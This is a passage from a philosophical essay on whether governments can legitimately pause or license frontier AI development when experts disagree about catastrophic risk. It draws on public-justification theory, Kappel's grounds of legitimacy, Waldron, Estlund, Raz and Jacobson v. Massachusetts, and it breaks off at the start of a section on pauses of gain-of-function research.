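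Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend the *convergence* reading, on which citizens need not share reasons, but each must have a sufficient reason of their own. The two senators would back a pause for incompatible reasons, which this reading allows. The founders are a difficulty because they have no reason to want a pause. Gaus asks whether each person would prefer the law to having no law on the matter, so anyone who sincerely and competently prefers no law has something close to a veto.

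How many rules the veto blocks depends on their other benefits. On the invented figures from earlier, someone who puts the risk at 0.01% expects $500 million of benefit from the disclosure rule, half of what it costs. He should accept the rule if he expects another $500 million from its side effects, such as earlier warning of ordinary cyberattacks. The testing rule would need $48 billion of side benefits, and the ban nearly $5 trillion. A convergence theorist could therefore accept disclosure quite easily but would need much better evidence to accept a ban.

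### How sure a skeptic has to be

Theorists of public justification imagine citizens who reason somewhat better than actual people do, though the theorists disagree about how much better. A founder who has never read the arguments for catastrophe gets no veto merely because he finds them silly. This may help the regulator answer objections from the many machine-learning researchers in Field's survey who barely knew the standard arguments. But the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study knew those arguments well and still put the risk far below 3%, so well-informed people can evidently reject the 3% estimate.

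A regulator can sometimes justify a rule even if the risk is below 3%, because the risk only has to exceed the rule's break-even probability, which is 0.02% for the disclosure rule. Suppose the founders' own estimate is 0.01% and the only alternative they consider is the expert's 3%. Then they should reject the disclosure rule only if they are about 99.7% sure that the expert is wrong. They should reject the testing rule, which breaks even at 0.25%, only if they are about 92% sure.

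It is reasonable to doubt the experts, but hard to justify being that sure they are mistaken. If Yann LeCun's figure of below 0.01% allows for the chance that he is wrong, he gives the 3% estimate less than one chance in 300 of being right. Physicists are at least that confident that nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, but they have a well-tested theory to support them. Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is that nobody has such a theory of AI, and that counts against very low estimates as well as high ones. The skeptic has a much stronger case against an expensive rule such as the ban, which even the expert should reject on those figures.

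### Whether the principle forbids too much

Tokson objects that the 2024 principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a great many existing laws and prevent most new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that only *reasonable* rejection counts. A factory owner who denies that lead is poisonous has no good answer to the evidence, so his rejection would not count.

That saves the laws that rest on settled science, but many laws do not. Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage destroys, and governments set one anyway. Few citizens could follow the mathematical models behind US regulation of health insurance, and the philosophers Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich argue that scientific and economic claims of this kind must be acceptable to all citizens before an agency acts on them. Hardly any agency could work under that condition. A committed libertarian might welcome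 this result, but Narayanan and Kapoor cannot, because *AI as Normal Technology* counts existing safety regulations among the protections against a misaligned AI system, and the condition would eliminate some of them.

Tokson's objection therefore works against the strict principle but is weak against the sliding scale. He is less convincing when he says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median answer in the 2023 survey that Kauk revisited was 5%, and even if most experts did hold the higher estimate, that would not make those who disagreed unreasonable.

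Some philosophers would instead reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that public justification was never meant for disagreements about facts. *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* (Bellolio, 2025) examines two reasons for this view. One is that factual beliefs matter less to people than moral ones. Harry Brighouse thinks that someone may become a different sort of person by changing her moral beliefs, but not by changing her empirical ones. The other reason is that factual disputes are easier to settle, because citizens trust the same experts.

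Bellolio, a political theorist at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile, rejects both. He argues that factual beliefs are often part of a person's worldview and show which group she belongs to, as in disputes over evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about the AI debate, that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to signal identity among people who work on AI safety. Bellolio adds that most laws combine factual and moral premises, and a mistake in either can lead to unjustified coercion. The founders would lose their company whether the legislature relied on bad theology or a bad forecast. He also replies that many citizens no longer trust the same experts. The experts themselves disagree about AI, so the idea that facts are easy to settle is even less plausible there.

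Bellolio concludes that governments have a duty to justify the factual premises of their laws, even to people who sincerely hold mistaken views. This helps the founders less than they might hope, because he denies that laws must accommodate fringe beliefs, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism. He also leaves open what common ground the justification should start from. The regulator can give the founders an explanation that they can examine and answer, but if they are entitled to one that they will accept, they have a veto again. Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that officials must explain the probabilities they use to the claim, much harder to defend, that reasonable rejection is enough to defeat a rule.

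### People who reject the estimate of safety

Bellolio warns that without such a duty, officials could invoke any facts they liked, and he mentions presidents who called climate change a hoax to avoid acting on it. So governments can rely on a disputed factual claim when they refuse to restrict something. Suppose a nurse has read Hinton and Bengio and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Her government lets the founders continue because it thinks the danger is negligible. She can reject that estimate as reasonably as the founders reject the regulator's.

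Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the principle limits what governments may force people to do, and nobody is forcing the nurse to do anything. But if she and her friends blocked the entrance to the founders' data center, the police would remove them. The police would do the same outside a bakery, so they seem to be enforcing property rights, which requires no view about AI. But the law limits property rights when someone's use of their property endangers others. A court would stop a man from storing dynamite in his apartment if his neighbors complained. When the state refuses to make a similar exception for AI, it relies on a judgment about how dangerous AI is, and the nurse rejects that judgment.

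A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can estimate the risk, yet also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They have since given their reasons, chiefly that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and leaves society relying on a single barrier. Many reasonable people reject those reasons too.

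If both sides can reasonably reject each other's estimates, the principle cannot choose between them without a default. Narayanan and Kapoor make liberty the default by putting the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. That presumption is sensible when a choice mainly affects the person making it, such as what to read or whom to marry, but much less obviously so when the choice may kill other people. In that case the presumption needs a separate argument, which cannot rest on the claim that the danger is imaginary, because the two sides disagree about exactly that.

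### When the experts themselves disagree

Governments met a similar problem in 2020, when they closed schools and confined people to their homes based on evidence that few citizens could check and that specialists disputed. Skeptics of AI risk like the comparison, and Lind (2026) uses it in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. The political theorist Andrew Reid agrees with most people that governments should have acted, but doubts that theories of public justification can explain why.

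Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, considers two ways to decide which expert claims a government may use. The first is to admit scientific findings as such. Klemens Kappel proposed in 2021 that a factual claim may support a law only if experts in well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. The second, suggested by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is to let citizens judge experts by their credentials, their honesty and how far they agree with one another. Both methods depend heavily on agreement among experts, and during the pandemic specialists disagreed about, for example, how well different distancing measures worked.

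The theorist can then call people unreasonable when they refuse to defer to the official experts, but this excludes many who reasoned well with the information they had. Her only alternative is to treat almost every factual view as reasonable, which makes hardly any restriction justifiable. Reid rejects that libertarian result because it would have ruled out any effective response to the virus. He has no theory that avoids both outcomes, and says that policy should take guidance from experts without simply following them.

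Kappel's test would exclude both the 3% estimate of AI risk and the founders' 0.01%. Reid thinks science in such cases can only identify a range of beliefs that a person may reasonably hold. A government must then choose a policy without expert agreement on any figure within the range, and doing nothing is one of the possible policies.

Reid's reason for rejecting the libertarian result carries over to AI only in part. When governments imposed lockdowns, thousands of people had already died and the disagreement was largely about remedies, whereas the founders deny that there is anything to remedy. They would say that inaction on AI looks intolerable only to someone who already accepts the estimate. But lockdowns took away whole populations' freedom of movement, while a licensing scheme for the most advanced models would directly restrict only a few companies, so it should need less justification.

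The pandemic also gives regulators a reason not to claim that they are only following the experts. British ministers often said they were "following the science", and critics argued that this hid political choices about who should bear the burdens. Epidemiologists are trained to study infections, and they tended to give less weight to lost schooling or income. A regulator who deferred to AI safety researchers or to company engineers would likewise adopt that group's priorities.

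### Whether a company has the same claim as a person

Public justification protects citizens, whom Rawls conceived as free and equal persons with their own ideas of how to live. A company is not a citizen in this sense. It has no conscience that a law could violate, and it exists because the state lets people create it on certain terms. One of those terms is usually limited liability. If the company causes a disaster, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and the public bears the remaining losses. Legislators who grant that protection can reasonably attach conditions to it.

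The founders, their employees and their investors are people, though, and they can object that a rule stops them from doing work they believe in. How serious that objection is depends on one's view of economic freedom. Rawls did not count owning a large business among the basic liberties. Gaus gives more weight to property, so the founders' loss would matter more on his approach. Patients and other users also have claims, and these are no weaker when a company voices them for self-interested reasons.

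Narayanan and Kapoor say the opponents of California's vetoed AI safety bill included self-interested companies, but also scholars and advocates of progress. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates mainly objected that the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. The principle fits these opponents best. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recall that the US government once controlled encryption software like arms and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations largely undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. That programmer had a much better claim to a justification than a company spending billions of dollars on training. A rule that covers only the largest developers therefore needs less support than one that forbids an individual to publish a model.

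### Policies that suit every estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that people with very different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove false. They call this *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks from any source instead of trying to keep dangerous technology in a few hands.

*AI as Normal Technology* sorts such policies into four groups, three of which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "no regret" policies. One strengthens institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press. Another builds capacity through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. A third includes early-warning systems, mandatory accident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. The "no regret" claim is believable because Casper and his colleagues,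 who take the dangers more seriously, recommend many of the same measures.

The fourth group of policies promotes competition, openly released models and several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course. That breaks their own rule, because the policies would do serious harm if the assumptions behind them were false. Nor can a government easily change course, because it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The nurse could reasonably reject these policies for the same sort of reason that the founders reject licensing.

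Compromise is difficult because a measure that helps if one view is right can do harm if the other is. Restricting access to powerful models might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power if AI is an ordinary technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman.

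Policies that build resilience also restrict people. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a pathogen. Screening would burden the laboratories that sell DNA, though they are not planning attacks, to prevent attacks that have not happened. It therefore has two of the three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is probably still a good idea, since someone could misuse synthetic DNA without any help from AI. But this example suggests that the real objection to licensing AI is its heavy burden and doubtful benefit, and judging these requires the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to avoid.

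The harder question is whether a government should stop at the measures that every estimate supports. Suppose those measures removed a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss. Someone who put the original risk at 0.01% would still expect a loss of $9 billion, and someone who put it at 3% would still expect a loss of $2.7 trillion. The first person may well be satisfied with that, but the second has no reason to be. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have been poor at resilience. As of May 2026, the two had seen no concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

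The reader who commented on the 2024 essay agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. Mandatory testing, with the power to block only models that fail, comes closer to meeting both conditions than anything in the "no regret" groups. If the skeptics are right, most models pass and developers lose some time and money. If they are wrong, the government has a chance to intervene, provided the tests can detect the danger. The founders could still object to the pass mark, which officials would have to set without an agreed estimate of the risk.

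## Votes, experts and legislators as grounds for binding dissenters

Democracies usually settle such matters with a vote. If a legislature set the pass mark for AI models after an ordinary debate, its members could tell founders who reject the risk estimate that they had the same vote as everyone else and lost. The founders might answer that losing a vote doesn't make them wrong about a fact. Voters can reasonably decide how much to spend on bridges, but an election can't determine whether a particular bridge is safe.

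### Affirmers and Deniers

In *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy* (2017), the philosopher Klemens Kappel examines policy disputes that would end if the parties agreed on the facts, which he calls *fact-dependent disagreements*. He imagines a country of Affirmers, who firmly believe some factual claim, and Deniers, who firmly reject it. The two groups share the same values, so they would choose the same policy if they agreed about the claim. They have debated it for a long time and shared their evidence, and each group has a theory of how sensible people on the other side went wrong. Kappel assumes that both groups can be rational, because they start from different background beliefs and trust different authorities.

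Suppose everyone in the country agrees that a one-year AI pause would be worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1%, and not otherwise. The nurse, who puts the chance at 10%, is an Affirmer, and the founders, who put it below 0.01%, are Deniers. Real disputes can also involve values. David Sacks would still object to a cartel if he accepted the risk estimate, and Kappel notes that people sometimes gain by presenting a clash of values as a dispute about facts. But if a purely factual disagreement already makes it hard to say which policy is legitimate, adding a disagreement about values will not make it easier.

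Kappel also assumes that a government needs as much justification for leaving people alone as for restricting them, because it is nearly always choosing between two sets of coercive rules. The founders therefore don't win by default, though they might under Narayanan and Kapoor's presumption in favor of liberty.

Kappel then sets out five requirements for legitimacy:

- *Distinctness*: a policy can be legitimate without being right, so the losing side can respect a policy that it thinks mistaken.
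- *Determinateness*: if people frame the choice properly and the political system works, at least one option comes out as legitimate.
- *Accessibility*: people on both sides can work out which option that is, and can agree on it.
- *Non-arbitrariness*: if there is a right answer, the features that make a policy legitimate also make it more likely to be right.
- *Reason-giving*: people have some moral reason to comply with a legitimate policy, though other reasons may outweigh it.

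He tries eight possible grounds of legitimacy and finds that none of them meets all five requirements in every realistic case.

| Ground | The legitimate policy is the one that | Requirement it fails | Applied to a one-year AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | both sides would choose if they knew the truth | Distinctness and accessibility | Nobody could call the pause legitimate but mistaken, and the two sides disagree about the true risk |
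| Full rationality | both sides would choose if they were perfectly rational | Accessibility or determinateness | The nurse and the founders each think their own estimate is the rational one |
| Reasonableness | both sides would choose if they had formed their beliefs with care | Determinateness | Careful people can believe 10% or 0.01% |
| Convergence | both sides rank highest in common | Determinateness | A choice between pausing and not pausing has no middle option |
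| Common ground | follows from the beliefs that both sides share | Non-arbitrariness and reason-giving | Officials would have to ignore the size of the risk |
| Majority vote | follows from the belief that wins a vote | Accessibility, and often non-arbitrariness | The losers think that the voters were misinformed |
| Experts | follows from what the experts believe | Accessibility | The nurse trusts Hinton and the founders trust LeCun |
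| Elected policymakers | elected politicians adopt on whatever view of the facts they see fit | Non-arbitrariness | Politicians could order or refuse a pause on a careless view of the risk |

Full rationality fails as a ground for binding dissenters, whether or not the same evidence can support different risk estimates. If the evidence supports only one estimate, the nurse and the founders each think it supports theirs, so they disagree about which policy is legitimate. If it can support both 10% and 0.01%, fully rational people would still be divided over the pause.

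Convergence looks more promising for AI than Kappel's verdict suggests. In his example, he would rather spend the summer holiday in Denmark than in Italy, and likes Poland least, while his wife has the opposite order, so they should go to Italy. If the only choices were Denmark and Poland, the method would give no answer. A government considering AI has more than two options, and mandatory testing could be the compromise, since the nurse prefers it to doing nothing and the founders prefer it to a pause. But the answer then depends on who writes the list. If the options were a permanent ban, a pause and no rule, and the most worried citizens ranked them in that order, the pause would become the compromise, so a campaigner who wanted a pause would have a good reason to propose a ban.

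Rawls's rule that lawmakers may rely only on uncontroversial science is a version of the common-ground approach. Kappel objects that officials would then ignore the fact that determines whether the pause is right, so they would get the right answer only by luck. The nurse would also have little reason to comply with a policy that may, as far as she can tell, end in disaster.

Kappel thinks relying on experts probably meets all five requirements when both sides accept the same experts. Such agreement may be possible on narrow questions about AI. Worried forecasters and skeptics might both trust a competent evaluator to find out whether a model can copy itself, even though they would disagree about how much the result should change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

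Kappel thinks the last ground, elected policymakers, is close to how many actual democracies work. Candidates campaign partly on their views of the facts, and voters can remove politicians whose views they come to reject. But he thinks a consistent defender of this ground must say that whatever policy a fair process produces is correct, regardless of the facts. That is hard to believe about a pause on AI, because a fair vote may give people a reason to put up with a dangerous model but doesn't make the model less dangerous.

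### When no ground is perfect

One of several replies Kappel considers is that only institutions have to be legitimate, so a policy is acceptable if it comes from the right institution. He answers that people must then choose the institution, and the obvious candidates are again majorities, experts and politicians, with the same faults.

He finds it more appealing to use different grounds for different cases. For AI, a government could let evaluators whom both sides trust decide whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and let the legislature decide how much risk to accept. But the grounds can conflict, as they would if the evaluators called a model dangerous and the legislature refused to act. Somebody then has to decide which ground takes priority. And where people disagree deeply enough, none of the grounds may be available.

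A government could also settle for the least imperfect ground. Kappel warns that it would usually have to trade the requirements against one another, because a ground that everyone can recognize may be a poor guide to the truth. Everybody can see who won an election, but winning one doesn't show that a politician is right about AI. Experts are normally more likely to be right, but they lose much of that advantage when they disagree as widely as AI researchers do, which strengthens the case for leaving the decision to elected politicians.

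Kappel's last suggestion is to treat legitimacy as a valuable feature of a policy, not a requirement. If legitimacy were required and no policy could have it, a government could neither pause AI nor allow it to continue, which he calls absurd. Under his suggestion, a government with no legitimate option would have to decide on other grounds, such as expected benefit, people's rights or fairness. This would bring the regulator back to the break-even calculation and the argument from risk imposition. She would have reasons for her decision, but she could not tell the founders that they ought to respect it even if those reasons were bad.

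The accessibility requirement could also be dropped, and Brinkmann (2023) gives a reason to do so in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*. He imagines a talented student whose tutors and classmates at an elite college treat him worse because of his race and class. The student drops out, and everyone, perhaps including him, concludes that he lacked ability. The injustice is real although the people involved cannot see it. Brinkmann argues that injustice can make an exercise of power illegitimate, so whether a government is legitimate may also be hidden from ordinary people.

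This is convincing about the student, but it doesn't help the regulator much. Brinkmann starts from a thin notion of legitimacy, on which a legitimate government is at least permitted to coerce people, whereas the founders want to know whether they have a reason to comply. They can hardly act on a reason they cannot discover. Brinkmann describes a conscript in a war that is just, but for reasons only a few politicians know, and finds it troubling to force him to fight. A government that stopped the founders because of secret test results would put them in a similar position.

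### An equal say

Several philosophers think that a fair procedure can give the losers a reason to comply whether or not it reaches the right answer. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that judges should not strike down the laws of a well-functioning democracy. He imagines a citizen whose side has lost a vote in the legislature. She asks why these few hundred people should decide, and why they didn't give more weight to the members who agreed with her.

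Waldron answers that she and her fellow citizens chose those members in elections that counted everyone equally. Giving more weight to the members on her side would have meant giving less to everybody else's members. He cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, when there are two options, majority decision is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favor of an option that gains a supporter. A two-thirds requirement for a pause would fail the third condition because it would favor the founders. A regulator who adopted the most alarming estimate any expert offered would favor the nurse. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's claim that majority decision is for these reasons "a respectful procedure" as well as a convenient one.

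A legislature could give the founders the same two answers about an AI law. The answers are less convincing when an official stops a training run under a vague old statute, because the legislators who passed it and the voters who elected them may never have considered AI. Waldron also limits his argument to countries whose elections and legislatures are in reasonably good order, though he doesn't require them to be perfectly fair.

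He makes another exception for votes that single people out. He thinks passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard, but may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. By the same reasoning, a legislature may set a rule for every developer above a certain size, but should not vote on whether to close one unpopular company.

In a later essay, Waldron follows Hannah Arendt in distinguishing majority decision from majority rule. For Arendt, majority decision turns into majority rule only when the winners go on to destroy the losing side politically, or even physically. The founders must therefore remain free to publish their case and campaign for repeal.

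Waldron writes mostly about disagreements over rights, and he concedes that a clearly better way of finding out what rights people have would count heavily against a vote. The concession matters more for questions of fact, because on many of them some people know far more than others. A legislature's vote on the boiling point of water, for example, would deserve no deference. His argument applies to AI mainly because nobody has shown that their estimates of catastrophe are reliable. He adds that legitimacy is partly comparative, so a defender of a procedure must show that it is fairer than the available alternatives. Without a law, the founders would decide for everyone, which they would find hard to defend as fairer.

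Thomas Christiano, another democratic theorist, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. He argues that everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favor their own interests, so a person who overrides a democratic decision because he is sure he knows better places his own judgment above his fellow citizens'. The founders would do this if they trained their model in secret after losing the vote. Christiano also thinks that a majority loses its authority when it denies some citizens their basic liberties or equal standing. Training very large models is probably not a basic liberty, but a law passed on evidence that its supporters concealed would be hard to reconcile with his requirement that people can see they are treated as equals.

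### Better than a coin toss

David Estlund objected in 2007 that if fairness were all that mattered, a legislature could toss a coin, which gives each side the same chance. He thinks people obey a jury's verdict, even a mistaken one, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth, and he wants a similar quality in legislation. On his view, a law has authority if it comes from a procedure that everyone with a reasonable point of view can accept as better than random, and as better than the other procedures that meet this condition. He doesn't hand power to experts, because knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give someone authority over them, and reasonable people could object to any list of experts. Kappel's requirement of non-arbitrariness comes from Estlund.

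The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its members. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The improvement is much greater in large groups. If 1,001 citizens vote independently on whether the risk from AI is above 1%, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

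The majority's 99.9% accuracy falls quickly once voters share their sources. Suppose 100 of the 1,001 citizens copy one scientist's opinion, and the scientist is also right 55% of the time. Each citizen is still right 55% of the time, but the majority is right only about 72% of the time. If 200 citizens copy the scientist, the majority is right 55% of the time, no more often than a single voter. The other 801 citizens favor the right answer by about 80 votes on average, which isn't enough to outvote a block of 200 when the scientist is wrong.

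| Citizens who copy one scientist | Chance that each citizen is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,001 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 100 of 1,001 | 55% | 72% |
| 200 of 1,001 | 55% | 55% |

Actual voters are likely to be at least this dependent on one another. Most of them know about AI risk from the same news reports and the same few prominent researchers, and legislators often vote as their party tells them. As Kappel points out, the losing side will also deny that the average voter is more likely than not to be right, since it thinks most voters have just made a mistake. A legislature can still do better than chance if its members hear evidence from both sides and make developers disclose what they know, but it cannot claim a probability of being right anywhere near 99.9%. Estlund bases his own case more on the value of discussion among people with different knowledge,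 and on the record of democracies in avoiding great evils such as famine, than on Condorcet's theorem. Amartya Sen's finding that functioning democracies don't have famines supports the claim about their record, but no government has a record of preventing AI catastrophes.

Being right more often than a coin toss is also a poor standard when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. If three of 100 new technologies would cause a catastrophe, a legislature that never restricted anything would judge 97 correctly, while one that tossed a coin would judge about 50 correctly. But the coin would probably stop one or two of the dangerous technologies, and the first legislature would stop none. Estlund's requirement is useful for AI only if it weights each mistake by the harm it does.

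### Doing better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz put less weight on whether a person had a vote. In his view, somebody has authority over you if you would do what you already have reason to do better by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgment. The founders already have a reason not to build something that kills people. If they would wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten and the regulator would wrongly clear one in 20, they should follow her whether or not they trust her, provided that she doesn't also block many more safe models. If she would clear one in five, she has no authority over them on this question, although she may still have it over a careless rival who would clear one in three.

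Raz accepted this unevenness, allowing that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. The founders may well know more about their own model than any official, so they could claim the same exemption.

The founders have a weaker claim to expertise about other companies. An evaluator who has tested models from every developer may recognize a danger that one company would see only once. The founders also can't control how fast their competitors move. If all the companies are cutting safety tests to keep up, each could do better by following a common limit than by relying on its own judgment, much as an excellent driver does better by stopping at red lights. This supports a common limit on the pace of development even if the people who set it know less than the developers. It gives little support to a licensing office that lacks competent staff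 and reviews each model in isolation.

Raz's view is hard to apply because it depends on who is in fact more reliable, and the founders and the regulator disagree about that as well. A government can make the comparison easier by publishing the regulator's results, including the models she wrongly delayed.

### The man who refused vaccination

In 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. State law allowed a town's board of health to require vaccination when it thought this necessary for public health, and adults who refused had to pay $5. The Cambridge board ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get a free vaccination. Henning Jacobson refused. At his trial he offered to prove that vaccination quite often caused serious and permanent injury, that it occasionally killed, and that it had made him very ill as a child. The judge excluded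 this evidence as immaterial, and the jury convicted him.

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld Jacobson's conviction for refusing vaccination. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the legislators must have known that some doctors rejected vaccination and, faced with opposing theories, were "compelled, of necessity, to choose between them". He held that no court or jury should reopen that choice. He quoted a New York court, which conceded that science might one day show the common belief in vaccination to be wrong but held that legislators could act on it anyway. Harlan also argued that if Jacobson could refuse, so could every other resident, and a whole city's safety would then depend on "the notions of a single individual" who enjoyed the protection of its government.

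Like the founders, Jacobson rejected the expert opinion behind a rule, and the state bound him anyway because someone had to decide. But the evidence for the rule was much stronger in his case. According to Harlan's notes, only two of the 552 physicians who answered the British Parliament's questions about vaccination in 1857 spoke against it. In an epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870–71, smallpox infected 1.77% of vaccinated people and 46.3% of those who had neither been vaccinated nor had the disease before. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The burden was also very different, because Jacobson could pay $5 and stay unvaccinated, whereas a fine that small would deter nobody from breaking an AI pause.

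Harlan was deciding which branch of government should choose, which doesn't settle whether Jacobson had a moral reason to comply. His argument also protects whatever the legislature decides. According to Jacobson's lawyer, 34 states had no compulsory vaccination law, and under Harlan's reasoning their legislators were as free as those in Massachusetts to make that choice. If Congress heard the evidence on AI and voted against a pause, the nurse would be in Jacobson's position and have to accept a risk she thinks reckless.

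In the judgment, Harlan said that courts must strike down a health law with "no real or substantial relation" to its purpose. They could also step in if officials acted arbitrarily and oppressively, for example by vaccinating an adult whose health made vaccination cruel. These limits partly answer Kappel's worry that politicians may base a policy on any view of the facts. A court could reject a pause that rested on a plainly invented danger, but it would almost certainly leave legislators free to choose between Hinton's view and LeCun's.

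US judges still disagree about how far *Jacobson* extends. In 2021, the Los Angeles school district required its employees to have a COVID-19 vaccine, and some sued, claiming that the vaccine only reduced symptoms and did not stop infection. In 2024, two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that *Jacobson* did not apply to such a vaccine. The third thought the case was moot because the district had dropped the requirement. Hughes and Reiss (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit's Nod to Anti-Vaccine Advocates*, faulted the majority for failing to accept scientific expertise. A larger panel of the same court reversed the result in *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Carvalho* (2025) without deciding that the experts were right. It held that a court need only ask what officials could reasonably have concluded, and that scientific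 uncertainty about the vaccine was irrelevant.

Judge Kenneth Lee dissented, joined by Judge Daniel Collins. He would apply *Jacobson* only to vaccines that prevent people from catching and spreading a disease, and he wanted to let the employees present their evidence. His narrower reading would still cover the founders, because an AI catastrophe would harm other people. But the founders would welcome his view that people bound by a rule should have a chance to challenge the facts behind it.

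The losing side then asked the Supreme Court to overrule or narrow *Jacobson*, arguing in the Health Freedom Defense Fund's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that it conflicts with later decisions on the right to refuse medical treatment. The legal website CourtDocket's *Is Jacobson v. Massachusetts Still Good Law?* (2026) reported in August that no case had overruled it, but that judges apply a stricter standard when a health rule affects other constitutional rights, and that federal agencies cannot use it to exceed their statutory powers. Religious objections raise such constitutional rights. On December 3, 2026, the Supreme Court refused a Maine father's emergency request to exempt his son from the state's school vaccination rules, as Totenberg and Hopz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*. The father's lawsuit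 continues, and Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted the emergency request, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026).

An order to stop training a model resembles ordinary business regulation, on which American courts usually defer to legislators. Courts might defer less on a ban on publishing a model, because some have treated computer code as a form of speech.

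### People outside the vote

Harlan described a state's power to protect health and safety as covering matters that lie completely within its territory and do not affect the people of other states. That roughly fitted an outbreak in Cambridge, but it doesn't fit advanced AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If Congress voted on a pause, it would represent the AI founders but not a farmer on another continent, although she could die in a catastrophe or miss out on a cure because of the delay.

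In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan named the question of who should have a vote the *boundary problem*. People cannot settle it by voting, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. One answer is that everyone whom a law coerces should have a say in it. An American vote on an AI pause does quite well by this standard, since the pause would coerce developers in the United States, and most of their owners and staff can vote there. Another answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. That implication seems to refute the principle for most laws, but it is close to common sense for a technology that might kill everybody.

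The two answers differ on permission. If Congress forbids the founders to train a model, most of the people it coerces have had a vote, but if it lets them continue, it exposes billions of foreigners to a risk they had no part in accepting, and it can't tell them that they lost a fair vote. So the founders, who had a vote, have less to complain about than the farmer. They could reply that a pause also harms her if it delays a treatment she needs. Many people think it worse to endanger a life than to withhold a cure, but that difference would be smaller under Kappel's assumption that action and inaction need equal justification.

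A treaty would bring in more of the people affected, though it wouldn't give them an equal say. If each country had one vote, Iceland's government would count for as much as India's, which represents more than 3,000 times as many people. Many governments also don't face fair elections. China has one of the largest AI industries, and Waldron's argument that dissenters helped choose the people who bound them would not apply to a Chinese developer stopped by a treaty. On Raz's account, the developer might still have a reason to comply if the treaty ended a race that neither he nor his competitors could end alone.

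Harlan also stressed that Jacobson had chosen to remain in Cambridge. The founders could leave, but leaving would not protect the people they left behind, because a catastrophe could start in a data center anywhere. If the US government ordered a pause and another government that thought the risk negligible invited the founders in, the two governments would be in much the same position as Kappel's Affirmers and Deniers, but without a common legislature where one side could outvote the other.

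## The pauses on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding a group of virus experiments that some well-qualified scientists thought could start a pandemic. Other equally qualified scientists, including those doing the experiments, thought the danger was close to nil. The experimenters were in much the same position as the founders of the AI company.

In the policy debate, *gain-of-function research* means altering a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, usually to learn how dangerous strains might arise in nature. Biologists also use the phrase much more widely. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) point out in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* that it covers the work that gave cells the ability to make insulin for diabetics.

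### From the ferret experiments to the funding pause

In the early 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed around 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Two laboratories looked for the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for those changes in the wild. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both made versions that spread more easily in mammals. Fouchier's passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

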